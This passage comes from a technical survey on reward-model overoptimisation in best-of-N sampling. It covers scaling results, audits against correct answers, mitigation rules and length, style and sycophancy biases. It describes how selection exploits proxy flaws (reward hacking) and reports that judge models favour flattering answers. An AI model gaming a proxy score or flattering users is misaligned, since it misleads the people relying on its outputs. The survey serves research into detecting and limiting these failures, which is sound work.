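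The formula can't hold for every N. It predicts that quality falls without limit as N grows, but the average quality of selected answers can't fall below that of the generator's worst answers. The formula is best treated as a description of the range of N tested.

### Proxy size, data and generator size

Larger proxies reached higher peak gold scores. α and β changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count, and β fell as the count grew. This let the team predict the peak gold score for a given proxy size.

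More training data also helped, but only above a threshold. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training four times on the same comparisons didn't improve the gold score, but training on four times as many different comparisons improved it substantially. The results also gave weak evidence that two proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons are equally robust to selection, even if they differ in size and amount of training data.

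Changing the generator's size had less effect on the turning point. A 6-billion-parameter generator gained less from selection than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because its answers were already better. But the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. Only two sizes were tested, so this is weak evidence that the turning point doesn't depend on the generator.

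### Comparison with reinforcement learning

The team also trained the generator against the same kind of proxy by reinforcement learning. The gold score again rose and then fell, but it fitted a different formula, R = d(α − β log d). Both the rise and the fall took far more KL divergence than with best-of-N. The same number of nats therefore represents different amounts of optimisation in the two methods, and a KL limit that is safe for one can't be assumed safe for the other.

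Best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning looked more alike when the team compared them at equal proxy scores. Reinforcement learning had a lower gold score at first but later reached a higher peak. Adding a penalty on KL divergence didn't improve the gold score at any given divergence and had the same effect as stopping the training early. The team warns that this result may depend on the training settings.

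### More comparisons, higher peaks

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, September 2026) proposes one for its effect on the height of the peak. In the experiments, the gold model has 70 billion parameters and the proxies have 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion. The generator produced 600 answers to each of 1,000 chatbot prompts, and the gold model compared 300 pairs of answers per prompt. The team trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. Each proxy then selected from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and the team recorded its largest average gain at any N.

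This peak gain grew roughly linearly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxies, a line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M. A line in log M explained 99.0%, almost as much as the line in √(log M). The two curves nearly coincide over the range tested, since √(log M) rises only from 2.53 to 3.55 between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the two larger proxies, statistical tests favoured √(log M) over log M. Returns diminish steeply under either formula. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by 25%.

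Aouad and colleagues derive the square root from a simplified model in which every possible answer has an independent, normally distributed quality with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes a share p of all answers relevant. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and nothing is known about the rest. The best available strategy is therefore to pick the best of roughly 2pM relevant answers that appeared in the comparisons. Combined with the limit on gain at a given KL divergence, this gives

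gain ≤ σ√(2 × the smaller of KL and log(1 + 2pM))

Beyond a KL divergence of about log(2pM), further selection can't raise this limit, and with a real proxy it risks overoptimisation. The KL divergence of best-of-N is close to log N − 1 when N is large, so the useful N grows at most in proportion to M. A strategy that the team proves achievable reaches its full gain with N growing as √M. A developer who collects 100 times as many comparisons could therefore raise N by a factor of 10 to 100. These growth rates don't give a value of N for any particular preference model, because p is unknown. A developer would still have to find the turning point once by experiment and scale from there.

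The theory describes the experiments only loosely. It assumes that a comparison gives no information about answers outside it, but neural networks generalise from one answer to similar ones, and the proxies in the experiments had to do this because all the test prompts were new. Two features of the experiments also complicate the match with the theory. The team increased M by adding prompts, so 600 comparisons covered two prompts and 300,000 covered a thousand, and some of the benefit of a larger M may come from more varied prompts instead of more comparisons. At N = 8,192, the estimate depends on a single top-scoring answer per prompt, or 128 answers in all.

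### An audit against correct answers

In October 2026, Gui, Shao and colleagues measured true quality as correctness, which needs no gold model. They tested 13 preference models on five tasks (65 combinations), using the stored answers from Preference Proxy Evaluations, with 32 per prompt. They called an upper tail bad if the four highest-scoring answers to a prompt were correct less often, on average, than all 32.

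Six of the 65 combinations had a bad upper tail, and all six were on MBPP+, a set of short Python programming problems. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each one lost between the best N and N = 32.

| Preference model | Pairwise accuracy | Best N | Loss by N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7B | 53.7% | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork-Reward (Llama 3.1 8B) | 51.4% | 2 | 4.3 |
| Nemotron-340B | 47.7% | 1 | 7.6 |
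| InternLM2 1.8B | 46.4% | 1 | 4.5 |
| InternLM2 7B | 45.2% | 1 | 17.1 |
| Starling-7B | 38.7% | 1 | 16.5 |

Only Eurus showed a rise followed by a fall too large to be chance. For Starling, Nemotron and the two InternLM2 models, picking one program at random was better than any selection by score. This matches the formula for adding a second candidate, under which the addition helps only if pairwise accuracy is above one half. Eurus fits the pattern that Yano and colleagues often found in real scores, in which correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers supply more of the extreme scores.

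Most of these failures are therefore cases of poor ranking, which an ordinary accuracy test on the same task would have caught. Across all 65 combinations, low pairwise accuracy predicted where a smaller N would help about as well as the measure of the upper tail did. A preference model can in theory be accurate overall and still fail among the highest-scoring responses, but the audit found no clear case of this.

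The wrong programs with high scores were about 13% longer than other wrong programs. They were also more likely to run without syntax errors, to include a description of the function and to come with an explanation outside the code. The team doesn't claim that these features caused the high scores.

Whether a preference model failed also depended on which model generated the programs. Eurus's four top choices were correct 13.0 percentage points more often than average when the answers came from Llama 3 8B, but 12.7 points less often when they came from Claude 3 Haiku. The other five preference models' highest-scored answers were also good with some generators and bad with others, so a safe N for one generator may not be safe for another.

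The preference models and generators all date from 2024 or earlier, so six in 65 isn't an estimate of today's failure rate. The audit could also have missed small losses, because a fall of one or two points would be hard to distinguish from chance. The 95% interval for Eurus's loss, for example, runs from 1.8 to 10.0 points.

### Hidden and mismatched questions

In a second experiment, Gui, Shao and colleagues tested best-of-N sampling on mathematics with N up to 256. One generator produced 256 answers to each of 500 competition problems and 1,319 school-level word problems, and four preference models scored them. When the preference models received both question and answer, as they normally would, none of the eight combinations of preference model and problem set showed a statistically supported fall.

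The team then changed the preference models' inputs while keeping the competition answers the same. The table gives falls in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets. If an interval includes zero, the fall could be due to chance.

| Preference model | Input | Pairwise accuracy | Best N | Fall by N = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | Question and answer | 74.1% | 64 | 0.5 (−1.2 to 2.2) |
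| Tulu 3 8B | Answer only | 58.1% | 4 | 6.0 (3.2 to 8.8) |
| Tulu 3 8B | Question masked | 69.8% | 96 | 0.8 (−0.7 to 2.3) |
| Tulu 3 8B | Another problem's question | 61.3% | 16 | 1.0 (−1.4 to 3.4) |
| Skywork 4B | Question and answer | 81.2% | 256 | None |
| Skywork 4B | Answer only | 79.9% | 256 | None |
| Skywork 4B | Question masked | 79.2% | 256 | None |
| Skywork 4B | Another problem's question | 63.9% | 8 | 2.3 (−0.3 to 4.8) |

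Tulu's results clearly worsened only when it received the answer without the question. This input also changed the format, because it put the answer where a user's message normally goes. When the team kept the usual format and replaced the question with "[Question omitted]", the decline nearly disappeared. The unusual format is therefore a likely cause, and a developer who sends a preference model wrongly formatted text could create a turning point that the model wouldn't otherwise have.

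Masking the question reduced Tulu's accuracy by only 4.3 points and Skywork's by 2.0, probably because a worked solution reveals most of the problem. Replacing the question with one from another problem reduced accuracy much more than masking it, so both preference models use the question when they have one.

### Limits of gold models

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment measures only the mismatch between the proxy and the gold model, not the mismatch between the gold model's labels and what people want. If the gold model overrates long answers, the proxy learns to overrate them too, and selecting them counts as a gain. Real losses could therefore be larger than the measured ones. In the riddle example, the gold model scored the pothole answer (0.55) above "A sponge" (0.48), so going from 10 samples to 30,000 counted as an improvement.

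Aouad and colleagues used a larger gold model from another family, which may make fewer mistakes, but the proxies still learn the mistakes it does make. Gold labels are also more consistent than human ones. To imitate human inconsistency, Aouad and colleagues drew labels at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities, which reversed about a third of them. Peak gains still grew in much the same way, although the fit was slightly looser. But random reversals don't imitate the mistakes that raters share, which do more harm.

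In two early OpenAI experiments, people judged best-of-N outputs at several values of N. In one of them, Stiennon and colleagues sampled up to 2,048 summaries per post and found that approval held up better when preference models selected the summaries than when ROUGE did. The team also asked labellers to judge summaries from generators trained by reinforcement learning to different strengths against an earlier preference model. As the strength increased, approval rose and then fell, and eventually the preference model's scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' choices. Overoptimisation therefore also occurs when the judges are people instead of gold models, although this reversal came from reinforcement learning, not best-of-N selection.

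In WebGPT, Nakano and colleagues tested whether a model could stand in for human judges. They trained a second preference model on separate comparisons and used it to grade the answers that the first had selected. Its predictions matched human preferences well for N up to 64. They expected it to overrate the selected answers at larger N, because selection would eventually favour answers that both models overrate. Gold models are therefore best supported at moderate N and least certain in the thousands, where the downturn in Gao and colleagues' curve may lie.

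### Reconciling the results

The gold-model experiments found overoptimisation on average over many prompts, while the audit found it in one task out of five. The range of N explains part of the difference. With the illustrative constants used earlier, the gain at N = 32 is 86% of its maximum and still rising, so an experiment that stopped there would show no overoptimisation. The audit does not show what happens at N = 10,000.

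Results also depend on how true quality is defined. A person might like a polished program that fails its tests, and a gold model trained on human rankings might also score it highly. Selecting that program would be a failure in the audit but could be a success in an experiment with a gold model. Selection by preference models did worst on code, where developers can often use automatic tests instead.

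Averages can also hide failures in particular tasks. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) scored robot actions using a physics simulator with deliberate errors rather than a preference model. Between N = 1 and N = 75, safe completion rose from 43.8% to 47.0% overall but fell in some tasks.

Current preference models may have later turning points than those in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Their proxies had at most 3 billion parameters and 90,000 training comparisons, whereas the largest Skywork-Reward-V2 model has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 26 million pairs. The trends for size and data both suggest a higher and later peak, but extrapolating them this far is guesswork.

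For text, this evidence suggests that at a few dozen samples, a preference model that ranks answers to the task badly is a larger danger than overoptimisation. Developers can detect this problem with a few hundred labelled answers from their own generator. Overoptimisation of an otherwise good preference model becomes a bigger concern at hundreds or thousands of samples, where additional samples also improve the results less. On the illustrative curve, going from 64 samples to the peak at 1,400 takes 22 times as much generation and increases the gain by 9%.

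## Selection rules that limit overoptimisation

Keeping N small limits overoptimisation, but it also gives up any further improvement that a reliable preference model could bring at larger N. Researchers have therefore proposed rules that change how a program picks the winner, how many candidates it draws or how it scores them. Most of these rules have a setting that the developer must choose, and choosing it well usually requires some outputs of known quality.

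### Softening the choice

Soft best-of-N draws and scores N candidates as usual, then picks one at random with probabilities proportional to exp(λ × score). At λ = 0 every candidate is equally likely, and as λ grows the rule approaches plain best-of-N. In an invented example, three candidates have scores of 0, 2 and 2.5 and true qualities of 2, 8 and 6.

| λ | First candidate | Second candidate | Third candidate | Average quality |
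|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 5.33 |
| 1 | 4.9% | 35.9% | 59.2% | 6.52 |
| 3 | 0.05% | 18.2% | 81.7% | 6.36 |
| Very large | 0% | 0% | 100% | 6.00 |

An intermediate λ works best here because it nearly rules out the poor first candidate but leaves the underrated second one a fair chance of being chosen. Khalaf and colleagues show that as λ rises, average quality changes at a rate equal to the covariance between score and quality among the returned outputs. So the best λ is where higher-scoring outputs stop being better on average. Unlike plain best-of-N, the soft rule depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score has the same effect as doubling λ, so a value tuned for one preference model may not suit another.

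Khalaf and colleagues first tested soft best-of-N on 60,000 responses to a single prompt, using artificial scores that matched true quality except at the top, where higher scores meant lower quality. Even when this reversal affected only the top 5% of responses, soft best-of-N with the best λ gave about 10% higher true quality than plain best-of-N from about N = 50 onwards. In a more realistic test, they trained proxies with 44 million parameters on a gold model's preferences, in some runs with 25% label noise. When quality under plain best-of-N rose and then fell as N grew, soft best-of-N with a well-chosen λ kept quality at its peak. If a proxy disagreed with the gold model throughout, the best λ was zero, which means choosing at random.

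The main objection to soft best-of-N is that it generates all N candidates to reach roughly the quality that plain best-of-N already reached at its own best N, which is smaller. The labelled outputs needed to find a good λ would also be enough to find that smaller N, and plain best-of-N would then take less compute.

Best-of-Poisson, another proposal from Khalaf and colleagues, keeps the highest-scoring candidate but makes N random. For each prompt, the program draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one and generates that many candidates. Because μ can take any positive value, a developer can adjust the strength of selection smoothly rather than in whole-number steps. The resulting distribution is also very close to the one with the highest average score for a given KL divergence. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, Best-of-Poisson needs at most 0.007 nats more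 KL divergence than that optimum to reach the same average score.

This precision has limited practical value, since plain best-of-N is already close to the optimum. Best-of-Poisson also gains less per candidate. With μ = 3 it draws four candidates on average, and the winner's average rank is 0.77, compared with 0.80 for best-of-4. Nor does it prevent overoptimisation by itself. In Khalaf and colleagues' experiments, the true quality of its selections rose and fell much as it did with plain best-of-N, so μ must be chosen as carefully as N.

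### Choosing N

Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune algorithm chooses N, λ or μ. The developer collects a sample of outputs once, each with a proxy score and a measure of true quality. The algorithm converts the proxy scores to ranks between 0 and 1, then solves for the setting at which a small increase would leave average quality unchanged. For plain best-of-N, a small increase in N gives more weight to outputs ranked above e^(−1/N) (the 93.9th percentile at N = 16) and less to the others. At the best N, the effects of these two changes on average quality cancel out.

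They also cancel at any N where quality stops falling and starts to rise, so the solution can be the worst N instead of the best. A developer can avoid this by using WebGPT's pool estimate to compare every N up to the size of the labelled pool.

Gui, Shao and colleagues tested a simpler rule on the 65 combinations of preference model and task in their audit. They used half the prompts in each combination to check for a bad upper tail. If they found one, they capped N at the value that worked best on that half; otherwise, they left N at 32. They then measured the effect on the other half and repeated the procedure with the halves swapped.

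The table gives gains over plain best-of-32 in percentage points of accuracy, with 95% intervals in brackets where reported. The comparison rule is soft best-of-N applied to the ranks of the scores.

| Rule | All 65 combinations | Six with a bad upper tail |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on N | 0.85 (0.19 to 1.68) | 9.24 |
| Soft best-of-N on ranks | 0.68 (−0.03 to 1.56) | 9.16 |

Almost all of the cap's average gain came from the six bad combinations. The soft rule helped those six nearly as much, but the averages imply that it lowered the results for the other 59 by about 0.2 points each. For most of the six, the best N was 1, which meant not using the preference model on that task. The cap also requires labelled answers from the generator in use, and its benefit may not hold for N above 32, the largest value tested.

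Yano and colleagues propose a stopping rule that needs no labels. Once a prompt has at least 32 candidates, the program fits two overlapping normal distributions to their scores. It treats the group with the higher mean as correct answers and the other as wrong ones. If the supposed wrong answers have the wider spread, the program calculates the crossover N* from the formula given earlier, stops once it has drawn that many candidates and returns the highest-scoring one.

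The rule was tested on 2,878 pairs of problem and generator, mostly in mathematics and programming, each with 10,000 stored answers. The table shows accuracy for three of the preference models, both over all problems and over those where overoptimisation occurred.

| Preference model | Problems | N = 32 | N = 8,192 | Up to 8,192, with early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 1.7B | All | 32.6% | 37.3% | 37.3% |
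| | Overoptimised | 15.8% | 3.7% | 7.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | All | 33.5% | 39.5% | 39.4% |
| | Overoptimised | 15.7% | 4.9% | 8.6% |
| RewardBench 2 model (Llama 3.1 8B) | All | 31.5% | 34.3% | 35.0% |
| | Overoptimised | 19.0% | 5.7% | 11.6% |

Early stopping used 28% to 32% less compute than sampling at the largest N, with about the same or slightly higher overall accuracy. On the overoptimised problems, it recovered between a third and a half of the accuracy lost beyond N = 32. A fixed N of 32 would have avoided that loss but lowered accuracy over all problems by three to six points.

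The rule depends on the higher-scoring group being the correct one. Wrong answers had the higher mean score on 11% of the problems, but early stopping could do harm on only 1.4%. On those problems, the correct answers also had the wider spread and would eventually have been selected. Yano and colleagues suggest stopping only if the two means differ by at least 1.0, which reduces the harmful cases to 0.4%. A larger weakness is the minimum of 32 candidates, which would have been too late for all six bad combinations in the audit. It is also unclear how to apply the rule to essays or pictures, which don't divide into right and wrong.

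### Penalising unusual answers

Preference models tend to be least reliable on outputs unlike their training data, and sampling more candidates produces more of these. Jinnai and colleagues (2024) proposed regularised best-of-N, which in one version multiplies each candidate's average similarity to the others by a weight, β, and adds the result to its preference-model score. A candidate unlike the others then needs a much higher preference-model score to be selected. The rule requires a value for β and a measure of similarity, typically based on lists of numbers that represent each text's meaning.

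*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) objects that the computation it needs grows with the square of N, because the program compares every pair of candidates. That matters if each comparison requires running a neural network. If each comparison only multiplies two stored lists of numbers, the 130,816 comparisons among 512 candidates take far less computation than generating the candidates.

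InferenceTimePessimism, the method that Huang and colleagues propose to reach their general bound on regret, limits how much any score can count. It multiplies an output's probability under the generator by

weight = max(0, (score − threshold) / β)

The weight rises in a straight line with the score, whereas in soft best-of-N it rises exponentially. The algorithm has two stages:

1. Draw N candidates, score them and find the threshold that makes their average weight 1.
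2. Draw a second batch and go through it in order, accepting each candidate with a probability equal to its weight divided by the largest possible weight. Return the first one accepted, or one further sample if none is.

Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, β is 0.2 and the first batch scores 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The threshold is then 0.35 and the weights are 0, 0.75 and 2.25. An output with a perfect score of 1 would have a weight of only 3.25. Plain best-of-N can make an overrated output up to N times as probable, but under this rule the limit stays roughly fixed however many candidates the program draws.

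Huang and colleagues compared plain best-of-N with InferenceTimePessimism on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, using several generators and an open preference model called OASST. As N grew, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then declined, while that of InferenceTimePessimism levelled off without a comparable decline. The average proxy score of InferenceTimePessimism also stopped rising, at a level that depended on β. The theory guarantees only a minimum, so results that start above it can still fall towards it.

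The best β depends on the preference model's squared error and on how well the generator covers good answers. Neither is known for a new prompt, so a developer has to tune β on labelled examples. Huang and colleagues argue that tuning β is still easier than tuning N, because β controls caution separately from the amount of computation. Yu and colleagues consider the method too conservative, and report that it seldom beat plain best-of-N with a well-chosen N in Huang and colleagues' results. The method can also generate about twice as many candidates, because it uses a second batch.

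Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, try to avoid excessive caution by adjusting the rule for each prompt. They rescale the scores to run from 0 to 1 and give a candidate with score s the weight

[1 + (α − 1)·s/t]^(1/(α − 1))

Here t controls how strongly scores affect the weight, and α controls the shape of the weight as a function of the score. As α approaches 1, the weight becomes exponential, as in soft best-of-N. It is linear at α = 2 and quadratic at α = 1.5.

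To set α, the program measures how far each of the top √N scores falls short of the maximum possible score. It divides the shortfall of the next score down by each of these shortfalls and averages the logarithms of the ratios to get κ. If the top two scores fall short by 0.05 and 0.10 and the third by 0.20, the ratios are 4 and 2, and κ is 1.04. The program then sets α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is the median κ over many prompts. A high κ makes the rule more cautious. It means that many scores are close to the maximum, which Hsu and colleagues call a heavy tail, although the term usually describes rare scores far above the rest.

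The Best-of-Tails paper reports tests of three generators with four preference models on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, with N up to 1,024. Best-of-Tails had the highest accuracy in some combinations. In others it only matched the cautious rule or plain best-of-N, as it did with a Llama generator and preference model on multiple-choice questions. The paper's formula for InferenceTimePessimism omits the original's threshold, so it can't exclude low-scoring answers. If the experiments used this formula, their results understate what the original can achieve.

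Setting κ₀ requires no labels, but this is also a weakness, because the shape of the scores isn't enough to tell whether the highest-scoring answers are good. Gui, Shao and colleagues tried to predict where a cap on N would help, using only the spread of the top scores. When they compared a combination that benefited from the cap with one that didn't, this measure ranked the one that benefited higher only 36% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 98% for a measure based on labels. They did not test Best-of-Tails, which uses a different measure. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate is noisy below about 50 candidates.

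Yu and colleagues' method, called caution, penalises unfamiliar candidates. They train a small network to reproduce the preference model's internal activations on ordinary answers from the generator. The network predicts these activations less accurately when an answer is unlike those it was trained on, and the method subtracts a multiple of this error from the answer's score. Training requires prompts and sampled answers but no labels. For each candidate, the method adds a similar amount of computation to scoring it with the preference model.

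The team trained the network on answers to GSM8K training questions, using a Llama generator with 3 billion parameters and OASST as the preference model. The table gives accuracy at the best N and at N = 512.

| Test | Score alone | Penalty alone | Score and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 81.3%, then 80.3% | 82.6%, then 81.1% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 13.6%, then 11.9% | 12.3%, then 10.1% |
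| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3%, then 1.7% | 22.9%, then 22.1% | 18.5%, then 11.0% |

On GSM8K, caution improved the peak by 3.3 points and the result at N = 512 by 9.6 points. The paper's reported 15.5% improvement is relative and compares caution's peak with plain best-of-N at N = 512. On the two harder tests, the penalty worked better without the preference model's score, so selecting the most familiar answer beat selecting by predicted preference. These two tests are therefore as much evidence that the preference model was poor as that the penalty is a good remedy.

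Part of the benefit may come from penalising answers in the wrong format. In one of the paper's examples, a long, wrong answer had the highest score of 1,000 candidates but lacked the required final line, and the penalty moved it to 996th place. In another, a short, correct answer in the right format rose from 976th to first. The method can't tell whether an answer is unusual because it is bad or because it is exceptionally good. This could be a serious drawback for stories or pictures, where people may value originality.

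The penalty's weight also needs tuning. On GSM8K, accuracy at N = 512 was 72.5% when the penalty made up a fifth of the combined score, and 80% to 81% when it made up three-fifths or more. Larger networks reproduced the activations better but detected unfamiliar answers less well, probably because they also reproduced the activations for those answers.

### Combining preference models

An ensemble scores each candidate with several preference models. Suppose three models give one answer 2.0, 1.9 and 1.8, and another answer 4.0, 1.2 and 1.0. The second answer has the higher average, 2.07 against 1.90, but only because one model gives it a high score. Selecting by the lowest score returns the first answer. A third rule subtracts a multiple of the variance between the models' scores from their average.

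In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste and colleagues (2023) tested these rules with five small preference models trained from different random starting points. A gold model supplied the training labels and measured quality. With best-of-N, the two cautious rules nearly eliminated overoptimisation and improved performance by up to 70% over a single preference model. Because the labels came from the gold model rather than from people, the experiments don't show how an ensemble handles mistakes that human raters share.

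The benefit depends on how far the models' errors differ. If each model's error has variance v and any two errors have correlation ρ, the average of k models has an error variance of

v × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

If five reward models each have error variance v, averaging their scores reduces it to 0.2v when their errors are independent, but only to 0.6v when the errors have a correlation of 0.5. With that correlation, adding more models can't reduce the variance below 0.5v. Suppose quality and a single model's error both have a standard deviation of 1, as in the earlier example of the winner's curse. Best-of-16 then improves expected quality by 1.25 standard deviations with one model, 1.61 with five independent models and 1.40 with five whose errors have a correlation of 0.5.

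*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found the same limitation in practice. Ensembles did better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in their fine-tuning seed, and both kinds outperformed single models. But some overoptimisation remained because all the members made similar mistakes, and all three rules favour an answer that every member overrates. Variety among the members therefore matters more than their number, but training separate base models takes much more compute than scoring answers with several models.

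### The value of labelled answers

The rules differ most in whether they need labels of true quality beyond the preference model's own training data.

| Rule | Settings | Labels of true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Soft best-of-N, Best-of-Poisson | λ or μ | Needed to find a good value |
| Cap on N | N | Needed for each task and generator |
| Early stopping | Minimum N | Not needed, but answers must be right or wrong |
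| Regularised best-of-N, InferenceTimePessimism | β | Needed to find a good value |
| Best-of-Tails | t and κ₀ | Not needed for κ₀, useful for t |
| Caution | Weight of the penalty | Not needed for training, useful for the weight |
| Ensembles | Members and how to combine them | Not needed for the average or the minimum |

A developer who has such labels could use them to improve the preference model instead, but a few hundred would probably achieve little. If peak gains grow with √(log M), as Aouad and colleagues found, adding 500 comparisons to 80,000 would raise the peak by about 0.03%. Labels aimed at a preference model's known mistakes, like those Skywork's procedure gathers, may help more than this estimate implies. The same 500 labels are enough to show that a preference model fails on a particular task.

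A few hundred labels may be most useful for choosing a different preference model. On the Python problems in the audit, capping N at 1 eliminates selection, while switching to one of the seven preference models without a bad upper tail could keep the benefits of selection. Khalaf and colleagues suggest that the labels for HedgeTune could come from a judge model or from a preference model that requires too much compute for routine use. Such a model could also rescore the few candidates that the routine model ranks highest.

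The audit suggests that plain best-of-N often does as well as the more elaborate rules with up to a few dozen candidates. The clearest exception is Caution, which beat plain best-of-N on GSM8K even at the N where plain best-of-N did best. The case for a remedy is stronger at larger N. Yu and colleagues found that accuracy on GSM8K also fell at larger N with two Skywork-Reward-V2 models of about 0.6 and 1 billion parameters, so newer training data hasn't removed the problem for small preference models.

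## Biases and fragility of the scores

A preference model is robust if its scores don't change when only irrelevant features of an answer change. Replacing a word with a synonym, or adding a typing error to both answers in a pair, shouldn't change which one it ranks first. A single pair of answers can reveal a lack of robustness, but overoptimisation also depends on how many answers are sampled. The same flaw can have no visible effect at N = 4 and determine which answer is selected at N = 1,000. A robust model can still be useless, for example if it gives every answer the same score.

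When irrelevant changes to an answer shift its score unpredictably, they act like random error and reduce the gain from selection. An irrelevant feature that consistently raises or lowers the score makes it biased, and best-of-N then tends to select for or against that feature on every prompt.

### How selection magnifies a small bias

In an invented example, a generator's answers average 200 words with a standard deviation of 80, and length has no connection with quality. The preference model measures quality perfectly but adds a small bonus for length, so that 80 extra words count as much as 0.3 standard deviations of quality. It still orders 91% of pairs correctly. If length and quality are normally distributed, selection gives these results:

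| N | Average length of returned answer | Returned answers over 200 words | Gain in quality (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 words | 50% | 0 |
| 4 | 224 words | 62% | 0.99 |
| 16 | 241 words | 70% | 1.69 |
| 64 | 254 words | 76% | 2.24 |

Quality keeps rising with N, so this isn't overoptimisation, and the bonus lowers quality by only 0.10 standard deviations at N = 64. But the returned answers are 27% longer on average, with no benefit to the reader.

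The shift is larger on easy prompts. If all 64 candidates are equally good, their scores differ only because of length, so the program returns the longest, which averages about 387 words.

### Length, formatting and tone

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested whether style can outweigh correctness in *RM-Bench*. For each of 1,327 prompts, they prepared a good answer and a faulty one, mostly written by GPT-4o. Each answer came in three styles: short, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type. The table gives pairwise accuracy for three of the nearly 40 preference models they tested.

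| Preference model | Good answer is longer or more formatted | Same style | Faulty answer is longer or more formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward (Llama 3.1 8B) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 88.6% | 67.1% | 34.9% |

The Skywork model had the highest average accuracy, but it did worse than random guessing when style favoured the faulty answer, with an accuracy of only about 30% on such pairs in maths and code. However, the test exaggerates the problem for best-of-N, because its short chat answers averaged 40 tokens and its detailed ones 350 to 490, and one generator's answers to the same prompt rarely differ that much in length.

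Newer preference models are still biased by style. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) built a test from Chatbot Arena votes, using pairs in which style conflicts with the answer people preferred. Five preference models averaged 32.8% accuracy, and a 1.7-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model scored 22.9%. The pairs were chosen because they are exceptions, so these scores measure how strongly the models rely on style, not how often they fail on ordinary pairs.

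A correlation between score and length doesn't prove bias, because longer answers can be more complete. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) avoids this problem by altering one feature of an answer and comparing the models' choices with people's. Preference models departed from human choices by more than 50% for vague wording and for jargon, but by only about 15% for structure such as lists, so people's own preference for structure explains much of the models' preference for it. Judge models chose sycophantic answers, which flatter or agree with the user regardless of merit, about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about half the time for people.

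### Corrections and their side effects

One common way to control for length is to fit a smooth curve to answers' scores as a function of their length, then subtract from each score the curve's value at that length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reward Bias Substitution* with five preference models on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended chat prompts. With all answers pooled, the average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037.

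The correction for length bias often failed among answers to the same prompt, which are the only answers best-of-N compares. On AlpacaEval, the four strongest models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and for three of them this preference was stronger than the original bias. On GSM8K word problems, all five models favoured longer answers after the correction, four of them more strongly than before. In one test, a correction lowered best-of-N accuracy on GSM8K by 3.6 percentage points.

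The overall correlation also reflects differences between prompts, as in Viola's comparison of selection statistics. A curve fitted to all the answers can remove the trend across prompts without matching the trend within any single prompt.

A correction can also fail on unfamiliar answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) describes a correction that uses the preference model's internal activations to reduce the influence of length on the score. When the researchers applied it to RewardBench 2, whose answers differed from those used to fit the correction, the correlation between one 8-billion-parameter model's scores and answer length rose from 0.369 to 0.441.

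Liu, Miao and colleagues instead choose corrections for each new set of answers. Their method estimates which combination of inputs to a scalar preference model's final layer rises with answer length, then changes that layer's weights so that the score depends less on that combination. It does the same for six other features, including confidence, formatting and sycophancy. It then uses the answers and their scores, without human labels, to choose up to four of these changes to apply. On the style-conflict test, average accuracy rose from 32.8% to 50.8%.

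The team also tested the method with best-of-N, using RM-Mistral-7B to choose among answers from Qwen3-4B, a small open language model. Claude Sonnet 5 graded the selected answers from 1 to 10 and marked those that were needlessly long.

| N | Preference model | Average words | Needlessly long | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Original | 246 | 65% | 4.84 |
| 16 | Corrected | 221 | 55% | 4.97 |
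| 64 | Original | 253 | 64% | 4.82 |
| 64 | Corrected | 220 | 55% | 4.85 |
| 256 | Original | 265 | 65% | 4.96 |
| 256 | Corrected | 228 | 59% | 4.97 |

The correction shortened the selected answers by 10% to 14% without lowering the judge's grades. The original model's answers grew by 19 words between N = 16 and N = 256, close to the 24 words expected from the invented example. With a Llama generator, the answers grew by only 4 words, so length doesn't always increase much with N.

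Suppressing one bias can strengthen another, which Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by reinforcement learning against a Skywork-Reward-V2 model, with and without a length penalty. The strongest penalty cut the average answer from 204 tokens to 170. Because a length penalty discourages hedging, it also raised the generator's expressed confidence from 0.80 to 0.84, while accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change, so measuring only that and length would have made the correction look successful.

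This happened during training, and best-of-N with moderate N would probably change the answers less. But Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that replaces the bias with another. They advise developers to use the corrected preference model in best-of-N or a short training run, with at least two generators, and to measure the length, confidence and sycophancy of the resulting answers. They reviewed 30 published works on such corrections, and none reported enough to rule out substitution.

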